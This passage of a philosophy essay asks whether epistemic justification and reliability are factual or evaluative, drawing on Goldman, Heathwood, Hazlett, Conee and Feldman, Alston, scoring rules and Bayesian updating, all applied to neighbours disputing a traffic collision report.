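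Lynch thinks reliability matters even where blame doesn't. For him, the important question is usually whether a society protects and promotes reliable practices in its courts, schools, museums, scientific institutions and universities, and he thinks the United States government is now undermining or abandoning them in all of these. This could matter more than one person's faults. Suppose the council deletes the camera footage and dismisses the officer who compiles the collision reports. Nadia may be as careful as ever, but she has lost the sources that made her care worthwhile, and blaming Tom won't restore them.

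This is a good reason to protect reliable methods, but it doesn't explain what makes a belief justified. Gélineau (2025) argues in *The true, the good and the justified* that we can't explain epistemic norms by how useful truth is to communities. Such an account can't satisfactorily explain what someone alone on a desert island should believe. It could also make some people's false beliefs acceptable if they were useful to everyone else.

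In his essay, Lynch takes reliable methods to be those that lead to truth, but he doesn't argue that reliability is a descriptive matter. Almagro can reply that "reliable" is itself a term of appraisal, so Lynch needs to explain how such a term can apply because of the facts.

### Goldman's factual conditions for an appraisal

When an inspector calls a van roadworthy, she approves it for use on the road. The word doesn't mean "has brakes of this strength and tyres of this depth", because people could call a cart roadworthy before anyone measured either. But if a van must have good brakes to be roadworthy, the state of its brakes can settle whether it is roadworthy. An inspector who passes a van with no brakes is mistaken, however strongly she approves of it.

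Goldman assumes that any definition of "justified" would contain other terms of appraisal, and he isn't interested in definitions. He wants non-epistemic conditions for applying the word, which rules out expressions such as "has good grounds" or "shows that". He allows "is probable" as long as it refers to how often something happens or tends to happen, not to how well the evidence supports it.

A condition that guarantees a belief is justified is surprisingly hard to find. Being unable to doubt a belief isn't enough. During the Watergate affair, someone might have been so blinded by the aura of the presidency that he couldn't doubt Nixon's honesty, whatever the evidence. A belief can also be unjustified even if it can't be false. A true theorem of mathematics can't be false, but a person may believe a very complicated one because of a muddled argument.

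Goldman thinks these conditions fail because they leave out what causes the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning often lead to error, and we call the beliefs they produce unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't lead to error. So he proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

The requirement for justification depends on whether the process starts from other beliefs. The shopkeeper's belief that the lamp is red comes straight from her eyesight, so it is justified if eyesight in such conditions is reliable. Marta's belief that the van ran the light rests on other beliefs, such as that the shopkeeper said so and is careful. It is justified if those beliefs are justified and Marta's way of reasoning from them is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to true conclusions when it starts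 from true premises. Goldman requires only conditional reliability here because we can't expect even good reasoning to reach the truth from false premises.

Apart from the vague question of how reliable a process must be, justification on this account depends only on what caused a belief and how often such causes lead to true beliefs. If the account is right, the facts determine whether Marta is justified, though she may not be able to tell. Goldman points out that someone who forgot her evidence long ago may still be justified in a belief she can't defend.

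Almagro could accept much of this. Goldman says he is explaining our ordinary standards, not prescribing better ones. The facts could determine whether a belief meets those standards without showing that someone who rejects the standards is mistaken.

One of Goldman's own examples makes this reply more tempting. Imagine a world in which a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, so it seems that it should justify beliefs. Goldman isn't sure whether it does. We could accept that it does, or we could count only how well a process works when nobody is arranging the world to suit it. Or we could judge believers everywhere by a list of the processes we take to be reliable in our own world. This last suggestion is close to Field's view, on which the person who judges a belief supplies the norm. But we put a process on the list because we think it leads to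 truth, and we can be wrong about that.

Some critics reject any attempt to explain justification by its connection with truth. Selim Berker, as Gélineau reports, compares it to the view in ethics that we may sacrifice a few people's welfare to benefit many others. Suppose Jonas could join a club of expert traffic observers, and learn hundreds of truths from them, but only if he first came to believe in horoscopes. Hardly anyone would say that this justified his belief in horoscopes. Gélineau answers that explaining justification by truth doesn't commit anyone to saying so. A belief is justified because of how the person formed it, and "epistemic value" is only a placeholder, so the explanation doesn't imply that we ought to promote true beliefs the way some philosophers think we ought to promote happiness.

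This seems right about Jonas and the club, but it makes the dispute over eight or nine out of ten harder to settle. The calculation that gave the neighbours their thresholds assigned positive value to true beliefs and negative value to false ones. If truth has no such value, we need another explanation of what makes a process reliable enough.

### Whether the question stays open

We can grant that a reliable process produced Marta's belief and still ask whether she ought to hold it. If "justified" just meant "reliably formed", the definition would settle that question, as it settles whether a bachelor is married. This is a version of the open-question argument, which G. E. Moore used in ethics against attempts to define "good".

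The argument doesn't refute Goldman, because he doesn't offer a definition, and words with different meanings can refer to the same thing. Heathwood's bolder reply, in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity* (2018), is that the argument works against definitions of moral words but not against definitions of epistemic ones.

Heathwood tests a definition by supposing that it picks out the right things and asking whether it also gives the meaning of the word. We imagine someone who accepts that a thing fits the definition but denies that the word applies to it. Whether the word applies is an open question if we think this person understands the word but has a false belief, and a closed one if we think they don't understand the word.

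| Proposed definition | What the dissenter says | Does the dissenter seem to understand the word? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is good in itself if it is a pleasure | "Malicious pleasure is a pleasure, but it isn't good in itself" | Yes |
| An uncle is a man whose brother or sister has a child | "Joe's sister has a daughter, but Joe isn't an uncle" | No |
| A bachelor is an unmarried man | "The pope is an unmarried man, but he isn't a bachelor" | No |
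| A belief is reasonable if it is likely to be true, given the person's evidence | "Given my evidence, it very likely rained, but it isn't reasonable for me to believe that it rained" | No |

The last remark comes from Sally, who has seen wet streets from her window in the morning, and it sounds confused. Heathwood allows that it would make sense if "reasonable" meant "prudent", as when Pascal argued that it is reasonable to believe in God even if the evidence is evenly balanced. But Heathwood thinks the remark is incoherent if "reasonable" means epistemically reasonable.

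Terence Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou offer a counterexample to this definition. Someone walks into a room without noticing a sign warning that the table she seems to see is a painted illusion. She reasonably believes that there is a table, although the available evidence makes this unlikely. Heathwood replies that a sign she hasn't read isn't part of her evidence. He adds that even if the definition needed revising, we could run the same test on the revised version.

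The weak point is the word "likely". If Sally means that her evidence strongly supports rain, her remark is confused because she makes an appraisal and then takes it back. But "likely" is then an epistemic term by Goldman's rules, and the definition explains one appraisal by another. If she means instead that rain has come before wet streets on nine mornings out of ten, she can still deny that it's reasonable to believe it rained, perhaps because the council washes the streets on Fridays and today is Friday. Heathwood would count the washing as part of her evidence, but then nine in ten is no longer the likelihood of rain. The reductionist needs a kind of likelihood that is a plain fact and also makes Sally's remark confused, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

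Heathwood's test gives a clear result only in clear cases. When Jonas says that the shopkeeper's report is 80 per cent likely to be true but that it isn't reasonable to believe it outright, he seems to understand the word "reasonable". He would sound confused if he said that her report made it more likely that the van ran the light but gave him no reason to be more confident that it did. For cases like this, Heathwood suggests defining a reason to be more confident in a claim as a fact that makes the claim more probable. So the case for reduction is much better for degrees of confidence than for the neighbours' yes-or-no question of whether it is reasonable to believe the report.

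Reductionists can also do without definitions, but they must then explain why "justified" refers to one factual property and not another. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) discusses the same problem for normative words generally. On one popular account, "wrong" refers to whatever property tends to cause people to use the word. Suppose the same is true of "justified". If Marta's community uses the word for beliefs from sources that are right eight times in ten, and Jonas's requires nine, then Marta can truly say that her belief is justified and Jonas can truly say that it isn't.

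Streumer thinks that reductionists can avoid this kind of relativism by copying the expressivists. They can say that a normative word refers to the attitudes of whoever is assessing the claim. Marta should then call her own claim true and Jonas's false, and Jonas should do the opposite. Streumer concludes that the remaining difference between reductionism and expressivism is unimportant. If so, this version of reductionism won't help Lynch much. On this version, there are facts about justification, but Marta and Jonas could know all of them and still disagree.

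### Cuneo on moral and epistemic facts

Other realists don't try to reduce justification to anything else. They hold that judgements of justification are normative, and that there are normative facts that make some of them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best-known defences of this view work by attacking the alternatives. Terence Cuneo's defence, in a book of 2007, is part of an argument about morality:

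1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Nobis had defended a similar argument in 2004 by examining the usual reasons for denying that there are moral facts. The logical positivists, for example, held that moral claims are neither true nor false because they aren't true by definition and we can't test them by observation. "We ought to believe only what we have good evidence for" seems to be in the same position, so anyone who is sure that this claim is true should doubt the positivists' reasoning about morality. Nobis quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who found it odd that so many people call morality subjective while hardly anyone denies that there is a real difference between reasonable and unreasonable belief.

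The argument can also be reversed. The error theorist Jonas Olson holds that there are no moral facts, agrees that either both moral and epistemic facts exist or neither do, and concludes that there are no epistemic facts. Which argument we should accept depends on whether we are more confident that there are facts about justification or that there are no moral facts. Critics reply that if Olson is right, nobody has a reason to believe his conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether this is an objection, since a theory could be true even if there were no reason to believe it.

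Others think there could be facts about what we ought to believe even if there were no moral facts, because belief by its nature aims at truth. If the light was green, Marta can tease Jonas by saying that the van ran it, or suppose so for the sake of argument, without making a mistake. But she is mistaken if she believes it, and this seems to follow from what it is to believe something. In *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse*, Hazlett lists Lynch and Boghossian among the philosophers who explain epistemic norms by the nature of belief. It's much less plausible that action has a built-in moral aim, because a cruel act needn't be a failed attempt at kindness.

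Heathwood separates epistemic facts from moral facts for a different reason, which is that only epistemic facts reduce to natural facts. Heathwood is a realist about both and doesn't welcome this result, because it means realists can't use epistemic facts to defend irreducible moral ones.

Whether Cuneo's first step is true matters little for justification, since he claims that there are epistemic facts only in the second step. The aim of belief offers limited support for that second step. It explains why Marta's belief is mistaken if the light was green, but not how much evidence she needs before believing that it was red. Jonas wants to believe the truth about the light as much as she does.

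### Hazlett's club rules

Realists, expressivists and Almagro all assume that judgements of justification are normative. Hazlett denies this.

Like Field, Hazlett doubts that the world as science describes it could contain norms that give us reasons regardless of what we want. He also denies that epistemic norms are just advice about how to get what we want, and he concludes that there is no good realist account of them. He then asks what we are doing when we call a belief unjustified.

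Hazlett answers that we are doing something like citing the rules of a club. If the Plantation Club forbids its members to eat peas with a spoon, a member who does so breaks the rules even if he doesn't care about them, and we can say so without implying that the rule is a good one. Hazlett borrows from Ernest Sosa, who notes that people in the coffee trade judge beans, machines and baristas by whether they lead to delicious coffee. Somebody who has come to hate guns may likewise remain an excellent judge of them. In Hazlett's view, epistemologists judge beliefs by their accuracy because of what they conventionally use "epistemic" to mean. The word is philosophers' jargon, and the earliest use in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from 1922.

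Hazlett supports this with an open-question argument of his own. Field argues that a claim about what a particular norm permits isn't evaluative, because we can accept it and still ask whether the belief is really justified. Hazlett thinks epistemic claims leave a question open in the same way. In one example, Andy has very strong evidence that he will lose his tennis match against Roger Federer, so he epistemically ought to believe that he will lose. But he needs confidence to have any chance of winning, so we can sensibly ask whether he really ought to believe it. We can also ask whether it would be worth anything to have a true belief about whether the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island is even.

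Hazlett thinks epistemic claims seem normative because the people who make them usually care about accuracy. If two gamblers trying to predict a match say that Andy epistemically ought not to believe he will win, they are criticising his belief. Two commentators interested only in his state of mind can say the same thing and add that this belief is exactly the one he should have before such a match. On this view, reliabilism can be a good theory of epistemic justification even if we can ask whether we ought to hold reliably formed beliefs, because such a theory doesn't have to answer that question.

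*Categorical Norms and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse* objects that Hazlett can't allow for norms that bind everyone. A norm is inescapable if it applies to you whatever you want, and categorical if it also gives you a reason to comply whatever you want. Conventions can be inescapable without being categorical. Where people greet each other with three kisses on the cheek, the convention may apply to a visitor who dislikes it, but it doesn't by itself give him a reason to kiss anybody. Many epistemologists think epistemic norms are categorical. They would say that the neighbour who trusts his horoscope has a reason to stop, even if he doesn't care about accuracy.

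The same paper questions what Hazlett means by asking what Andy *really* ought to believe. If Hazlett is asking whether Andy ought in any sense to believe that he will lose, the answer is plainly yes, since Andy epistemically ought to. If he is asking whether Andy morally ought to, the answer has no bearing on epistemic norms. The question makes most sense if it is about what Andy ought to believe overall, but that can be an open question even if epistemic norms are binding. Suppose Sandra ought to give to charity and also ought to save for her daughter's education, but has little spare cash. Her asking what she ought to do overall doesn't show that either obligation is unreal.

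This is a good reply to Hazlett's argument about Andy, but it doesn't show that epistemic norms are categorical. The paper says the categorical view is the natural starting point, and that expressivists can accept it while Hazlett can't. Hazlett could answer that people who care about accuracy would naturally think everyone has a reason to pursue it, whether or not that's true.

### Normative disputes with right answers

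Lynch can accept Almagro's point that "justified" is a term of appraisal and still hold that the facts determine which of two methods leads to truth more often. Almagro would add that we make such comparisons from a perspective, but if he means only that somebody has to make them, Lynch need not object.

If Goldman is right, the neighbours use an evaluative word, but facts about how Marta formed her belief settle most disputes about whether she is justified. Where our ordinary standard is vague, Marta and Jonas would be like two people arguing about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Their question would have no definite answer, rather than one answer from Marta's perspective and another from Jonas's.

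Hazlett would say that Almagro puts the normative dispute in the wrong place. Whether horoscopes lead to accurate beliefs about collisions is a descriptive question, and so is how the conventions of epistemology weigh missed truths against errors. The neighbours' dispute becomes normative only when they ask whether to follow those conventions or change them, and then the consequences for the driver and the cyclist are as relevant as anything about evidence.

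Realists like Cuneo can accept nearly everything that Almagro says. They can agree that the question of which perspective is better is normative, and that no amount of camera footage need settle it. But they believe in normative facts as well as the kind that cameras record, so a dispute can be normative and still have a right answer. There may be a fact about whether eight out of ten is enough, in which case Marta or Jonas is wrong. Or the fact may be that either policy is permissible, in which case each is wrong to insist that the other should change.

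Realists differ about whether we could find this answer. Boghossian thinks that if there are objective facts about which epistemic principles are true, we should be able to reach justified beliefs about them. The minimal realism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes is only the view that epistemic facts exist and don't depend on our minds. On that view, Marta and Jonas may never learn who is right. A right answer that nobody can identify won't end their argument, but it does mean they are trying to find something out. Marta should therefore treat Jonas's doubts as possible evidence that she is wrong, not merely as a sign that he prefers a different policy.

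To rule this out, Almagro would have to argue that there are no normative facts. Field does argue for this. But in his reply to Lynch, Almagro uses only Field's claim that some perspectives are better than others for particular purposes, which realists can also accept.

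## Whether reliability can be measured without a value judgement

Lynch's comparison of two narratives works only if people with different standards can find out which methods are reliable. To calculate the proportion of a method's beliefs that are true, they first have to decide which method produced each belief and in which circumstances the method has to work. To say which of two methods is better, they also have to decide how bad an error is compared with a missed truth. If these decisions are value judgements, Almagro can say that the comparison isn't purely factual.

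### Which method a belief came from

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that nobody has a principled way to make the first of these decisions. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only types of process have success rates, and this process belongs to countless types. Smith was using her eyes, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (a pane of glass), which is usually an unreliable method.

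The shopkeeper's report about the van raises the same problem. Suppose four of her ten earlier reports concerned accidents in low sun, and the camera footage confirmed two of those and all six of the others. Suppose also that the street's residents have made 70 reports in all, including hers.

| Type of report | Earlier reports | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a resident of the street | 70 | 49 | 70% |
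| By the shopkeeper | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| By the shopkeeper in low sun | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If the sun was low when the van came through, her report belongs to all three types. Marta believes witnesses who are right at least two thirds of the time, so she should believe this report if she uses either of the first two rates but not if she uses the third.

Choosing whichever process type fits our verdict in each case doesn't explain that verdict. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that the suitable type of horse wins races, then looking at the results to see which horses were suitable. Reliabilists also can't sort beliefs by whether they rest on adequate evidence. This would give sensible results, but it requires judging the evidence, and reliabilists set out to explain justification without such judgments.

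Everyday categories of belief-forming process are too broad. A quick glance reliably tells us that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. If we instead group together only processes with exactly the same causes and the same resulting belief, anyone who believes a mathematical truth has used a perfectly reliable process, however muddled their reasoning, because that process can produce only that one true belief. Conee and Feldman also imagine Jones, who concludes that a tree is an elm because the number of notches on its leaf, divided by six, is nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that many notches, his process is as reliable as an expert's. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

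Others are more hopeful. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes Jack Lyons's proposal to leave the classification to cognitive science. The relevant type is then the procedure the mind uses to process the information, along with any psychological variables that affect it, such as how the person's attention is divided. Beddor also reports experiments in which Jönsson showed people clips from the crime series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a belief. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up experiment, some participants rated how reliable the character's method was, and others rated how justified the belief was. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated.

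This is some evidence that people classify methods in similar ways without a theory. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, thinks the disagreement with Conee and Feldman is partly about how often people do this, so philosophers can't resolve it by debate alone. But people who all say that the shopkeeper *saw* the red lamp might still disagree about whether to measure her reliability only by what she saw in low sun.

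If we only want to predict whether her report is true, the facts offer a good deal of guidance. The colour of her shoes doesn't matter, but low sun does if it changes her success rate. We may have to choose between ten roughly similar cases and four very similar ones, but that is mainly a problem of too little data. It is harder to choose a success rate for judging justification. Jones's notches are a perfect guide to elms, yet hardly anyone would call his belief justified. So a success rate that is ideal for prediction may be the wrong one for deciding who is justified, and people who look for the right one may have to rely on their sense of what good reasoning is.

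### Where and when a method has to work

Methods also work better at some times than at others. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that storm forecasts are right more often than they were before modern observation technology, but may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Whether storm forecasting is reliable could depend on whether we count every forecast ever made, only recent ones, or future ones too. Frise thinks reliabilists generally don't say which forecasts count.

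Suppose police collision reports have been right 95 per cent of the time for decades, but for the past year an officer in Nadia's town has been falsifying half of them. Nadia has no way of knowing this. Her method of checking the reports is excellent judged by the longer record and poor judged by the recent local one.

The new evil demon problem is a more extreme case. Stewart Cohen discovered it and first published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes a version in which Norma walks in a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a computer produces them while she floats in a vat, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Many people think Vicki is as justified as Norma, since she responds to her experiences in the same way and can't detect the deception. If they are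 right, a belief can be justified even though the method behind it almost always fails.

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki is justified and say she is only rational, or blameless in the way someone raised to trust a bad tradition may be. But Beddor thinks a deceived thinker seems to do more than avoid blame. If it seems to her that she is sipping coffee, it would be odd to say she ought to suspend judgement or believe she isn't.

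Other reliabilists judge Vicki's method by how well it works in other possible worlds. In 1986 Goldman proposed using "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because it wasn't clear which beliefs counted or who "we" were. He also considered creatures who accurately detect distant events by clairvoyance waves, much as we detect things by light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance would fail in any normal world.

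Ernest Sosa distinguished two sorts of justification. One requires a method that works in the believer's own world, and the other requires a method that works in the speaker's world. We can truly call Vicki justified in the second sense. But Graham objects that the clairvoyant creatures could then truly call their own beliefs justified while we truly called those same beliefs unjustified. Beddor imagines the deceiving demon looking at us and truly calling our beliefs about what we see unjustified. The verdict then depends on who is judging, as it does with Field's norms.

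The most promising way to keep preferences out of measuring reliability is to appeal to biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist as a result of pumping blood. Similarly, creatures like us have vision because it represents our surroundings accurately, so we could test its reliability in the conditions where it can do that. Those conditions would depend on evolution, not on what anybody wants. But Beddor notes that this doesn't help with a deceived thinker whose ancestors the demon also deceived, because her vision never acquired that function.

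Both sides of this debate agree on the success rates of Vicki's method, which fails in the vat and works in the park. *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* describes the intuition behind the problem, that deceived thinkers have all the same justified beliefs as we do, as "an evaluative judgment about sameness". The two sides disagree about which success rate matters when we make that judgement, and measuring Vicki's eyesight again wouldn't settle their disagreement.

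### Truths gained and errors avoided

William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that gaining truth and avoiding error are two different aims. A person could avoid every error by believing nothing, or gain every truth by believing everything. James thought people who would rather have no beliefs than risk a false one only show how much they fear being fooled.

Suppose that over a year source A makes 100 claims about local accidents, 95 of them true, and source B makes 400, 340 of them true. If each truth counts +1 and each error −*k*, where *k* has the same role as *w* in the neighbours' thresholds, then A scores 95 − 5*k* and B scores 340 − 60*k*. B has 245 more truths than A and 55 more errors, so A scores higher only if *k* is greater than 245/55, or about 4.45. Suppose also that a third source, C, makes 100 claims, 80 of them true.

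| Value of *k* | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 280 | 60 |
| 4 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| 10 | 45 | −260 | −120 |

A beats C for every positive *k*, because it has 15 more truths and 15 fewer errors. Marta's *k* is 2 and Jonas's is 9, so they will disagree about A and B, but neither has any reason to prefer C to A. They could agree about A and B without having the same *k*. If Jonas lowered his *k* from 9 to 4, he would choose B, as Marta does.

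We can calculate success rates without choosing *k*, and they are 95 per cent for A, 85 for B and 80 for C. But a source that made only one claim all year, that Tuesday comes after Monday, would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Anyone who ranks sources by success rate alone has decided that missed truths don't count, and so has already answered James's question.

Philosophers sometimes give an answer implicitly. *Externalism About Knowledge*, by Oliveira, quotes Sosa's description of an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps to maximise "one's surplus of truth over error". If the surplus is the number of truths minus the number of errors, *k* is 1 and B wins easily. According to Frise, Goldman once required a reliable process to produce more than one truth for each error, without saying how many more. When *k* is 1, the neighbours' threshold, *k*/(1 + *k*), also falls at one truth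 per error. These standards treat every truth as equally valuable, though B's extra truths may be about trivial matters such as scratched bumpers.

### Two honest ways to score a forecast

People who give probabilistic forecasts don't have to decide when to believe something outright, but someone still has to decide how to score the probabilities. Suppose X and Y forecast the same ten events, and all ten happen. X gave nine of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01. Y gave all ten 0.6.

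The squared-error score is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and 1 (since the event happened). The logarithmic score is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, and lower is better on both scores.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error score | 9 × 0.01 + 0.98 = 1.07 | 10 × 0.16 = 1.60 |
| Logarithmic score | 9 × 0.105 + 4.605 = 5.55 | 10 × 0.511 = 5.11 |

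X does better on the first score and Y on the second. Both scores are legitimate, because forecasters expect to do best on either one if they say what they really think. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely. If she announces 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and announces 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and announces *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. She also does better to be honest on the logarithmic score, where she expects a penalty of 0.61 if she announces 0.7 and 0.76 if she announces 0.9.

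Some scores reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a forecaster who is 70% confident would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 for announcing 1.

This requirement rules out some scores, but it only compares the forecasts one person could make given her beliefs. It doesn't settle how to weigh X's one terrible forecast against Y's ten mediocre ones. On the squared-error score, the penalty for a single event can't exceed 1. X gains 0.15 on Y for each of the nine good forecasts, or 1.35 in total, and loses only 0.82 on the bad one, so X does better. On the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, and is infinite at zero. X gains about 3.65 on the nine good forecasts and loses about 4.09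 on the bad one, so Y does better.

We could defend the logarithmic score by pointing out that, if the events were independent, Y gave all ten together a probability of about 0.0060 and X gave them only 0.0039. Someone who wants forecasts that are usually close may not care about this. But a third forecaster who gave each of the ten events 0.9 would beat both X and Y on either score, and on any other score that penalizes forecasters less for giving a higher probability to what happened.

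### Factual once the choices are stated

Someone sympathetic to Almagro could conclude that reliability is entirely evaluative, because every ranking depends on someone's choices. On the opposite reading, reliability is not evaluative at all once we have stated those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports the reliabilist view that we can understand reliability without using any unexplained epistemic notions.

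The second reading is right about the figures. Marta and Jonas can agree that A scores 70 and B scores 40 when *k* is 5, just as they can agree on how much fuel two cars use. If one car uses less fuel in town and the other uses less on the motorway, which is more economical depends on where you drive. Fuel consumption is still not a matter of opinion, and a car that uses less in both places is more economical for everybody.

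However, people who argue about sources seldom state their choices. When Jonas says that the shopkeeper is unreliable, he is telling Marta not to take the shopkeeper's word, rather than reporting a score for a certain *k*. They can agree on the figures and still argue about whether Marta should take it.

How much this matters depends on whether the ranking changes when we try other types, periods and weights. A newspaper column that blames collisions on the drivers' star signs will presumably do worse than police reports whichever reasonable choices we make, so its defenders can't say they merely disagree about the value of truth. But the order of A and B changes at 4.45, and the shopkeeper's ranking also depends on our choices if her record is much worse in low sun.

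### Whether shared purposes make the choices for us

Lynch's defenders could reply that we don't make these choices at random. We ask whether a source is reliable because we want to know whether to rely on it, and this purpose may determine what to count.

Context sometimes settles which type of process someone is calling reliable. Conee and Feldman describe a man who starts his old car by rolling it downhill in gear, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and who says that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everybody knows which type he means. Mark Heller thinks that context does this for the word "reliable" generally. *Reliabilism and Relativism* defends a modified version of his view, on which the relevant type of process is relative to the context. Sosa suggests that the relevant types are those about which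 the believer's community can usefully generalise.

Conee and Feldman reply that a person who says "Smith knows that there is a maple tree nearby" usually has no type of process in mind. A person who does may have the wrong one in mind. Jones might say that Smith can't know which bird she saw because she only glimpsed it in bad light, when in fact she recognised its song. Conee and Feldman also note that a community could usefully generalise about several types at once.

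These are good objections to a theory of justification, but they are less damaging if we only want to measure sources for a particular job. Suppose an insurer pays claims on the basis of accident reports, and a wrong payment costs it five times what a right one is worth. Then *k* is 5, and the insurer should use A instead of B. It should also look at reports made in light and traffic similar to those in its future claims. Someone could work this out without sharing the insurer's aims.

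But an error has different consequences for the cyclist, the driver and the insurer. A shared purpose produces agreement, and political opponents often don't share one. Someone who mainly fears false accusations will want a higher *k* for crime reports than someone who mainly fears that crimes will go unnoticed. Comparisons of how different people rate news sources test how much such differences matter in practice. Even if people agree on how much weight to give an error, that may not settle everything we mean by "justified". Gélineau argues that the value of truth explains only some epistemic norms, and that others come from the proper working of the mechanisms by which we form and revise beliefs.

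### Alston's list of merits

In his earlier work, Alston tried to find the best concept of justification. Alston (1993), in *Epistemic Desiderata*, proposes that we stop looking for one. He thinks that philosophers who argue about justification are often picking out different good features of beliefs and giving each of them the same name. He would replace the single notion with a list of merits, including these:

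- The belief rests on adequate grounds.
- The person has adequate grounds, whether or not the belief rests on them.
- The person formed the belief in a reliable way.
- The person can tell just by reflecting what the grounds are, and perhaps whether they are adequate.
- The person knows that the grounds are adequate.

One of Alston's examples shows how one of the first two can hold without the other. His wife told him this morning that she would be out for most of the day. He has forgotten this for the moment, but the beautiful spring day leads him to believe that she is out. What she told him is a good reason for his belief, but he doesn't base the belief on it.

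The people who argue over whether justification requires one of these features don't deny that the feature is worth having, but they could still share one concept of justification and disagree about which feature it is. Alston's main evidence that they are using different concepts is that their initial ideas of justification have too little in common, so that they disagree even about which beliefs are clear examples of it. He also has conflicting intuitions about deceived thinkers, who have the same grounds as we do but fail miserably to reach the truth. He takes this conflict as a sign that we are confusing two merits. On his approach, we can say that Vicki's grounds would satisfy her on careful reflection and that her method is unreliable where she is, without having to add a verdict on whether she is justified.

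This works well for Vicki, and for Nadia and her falsified police reports. It also helps when one person defends a believer's conduct and another attacks her method. But the list leaves some choices open. Alston assumes that we understand reliable belief formation well enough, and sets aside the question of which beliefs to group together. He explains one version of "adequate" as making the belief objectively probable, which leaves open how probable it must be. He also says that the importance of each merit depends on our interests, aims and problems.

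Alston moves the value judgement to where people can see it, but he does not eliminate it. A friend deciding whether to blame Marta for believing the shopkeeper will care most about what evidence she had. The insurer will care most about whether reports like the shopkeeper's are usually true. They can give different answers without either misunderstanding justification. Marta and Jonas, who have to sign the same letter to the insurer, still need to decide how probable the report must be before they sign.

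## Whether shared evidence ends the disagreement

Marta and Jonas can argue about how probable a report must be to justify belief only once they agree on how probable it is. If disputes about justification were purely about facts, people who shared enough evidence would eventually stop having them, as they sometimes do.

### A source that two people rate differently

A local news site carries a story that the lights at the junction were faulty on the day of the collision. Before reading it, Marta and Jonas each gave this claim an even chance. Marta thinks that the site is right 80 per cent of the time. Jonas thinks it is right 30 per cent of the time, because he believes it lives on rumours that somebody has an interest in spreading. Suppose both think that the site is as likely to be right if the lights were faulty as if they weren't. By Bayes's rule, Marta's probability for the claim is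 now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the same calculation takes Jonas to 0.3. One story has moved them from complete agreement to a gap of 0.5, although both have reasoned correctly. Jonas hasn't ignored the story. If a source is usually wrong, its reporting something is a reason to doubt it.

They apply the same standard for believing the news and disagree only about how often the site is right. To check, they go through the site's old stories and pick ones whose outcomes they both accept.

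How far the results should move them depends on how firmly they hold their opinions. A statistician might represent Marta's opinion by a distribution called Beta(8, 2) and Jonas's by Beta(3, 7). Marta then reasons as if she had already seen the site get 8 stories right and 2 wrong, and Jonas as if he had seen it get 3 right and 7 wrong. Each adds the new results to this imagined record and estimates the site's accuracy as the proportion of right stories in the total.

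| Stories checked | Right | Marta's estimate | Jonas's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 20 | 16 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 19/30 = 0.63 |
| 200 | 160 | 168/210 = 0.80 | 163/210 = 0.78 |

After *n* checks, the gap between their estimates is 5/(10 + *n*), whatever the results, because each check adds the same thing to both records. If the site had got only 40 of the 200 stories right, Marta would have ended at 0.23 and Jonas at 0.20. Their probabilities for the faulty lights change with their estimates, so those probabilities converge too, even though neither has learned anything more about the lights.

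### What convergence requires

Jonas moved quickly because his imagined record was short. If he had started with 300 right and 700 wrong, his first estimate would still have been 0.3, but 200 checks would have raised it only to 0.38, and he would have needed 20,000 to reach 0.78. If he were certain that the site never does better than a coin toss, his estimate would rise towards 0.5 but never pass it. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting probabilities, so no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

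They also have to agree about what the checks are evidence of. Suppose Jonas thinks the site is careful about small matters so that readers will trust it about large ones. He can accept that it was right about 160 roadworks and bin collections and still doubt the story about the lights. His theory may be far-fetched, but only checks on more important stories would count against it.

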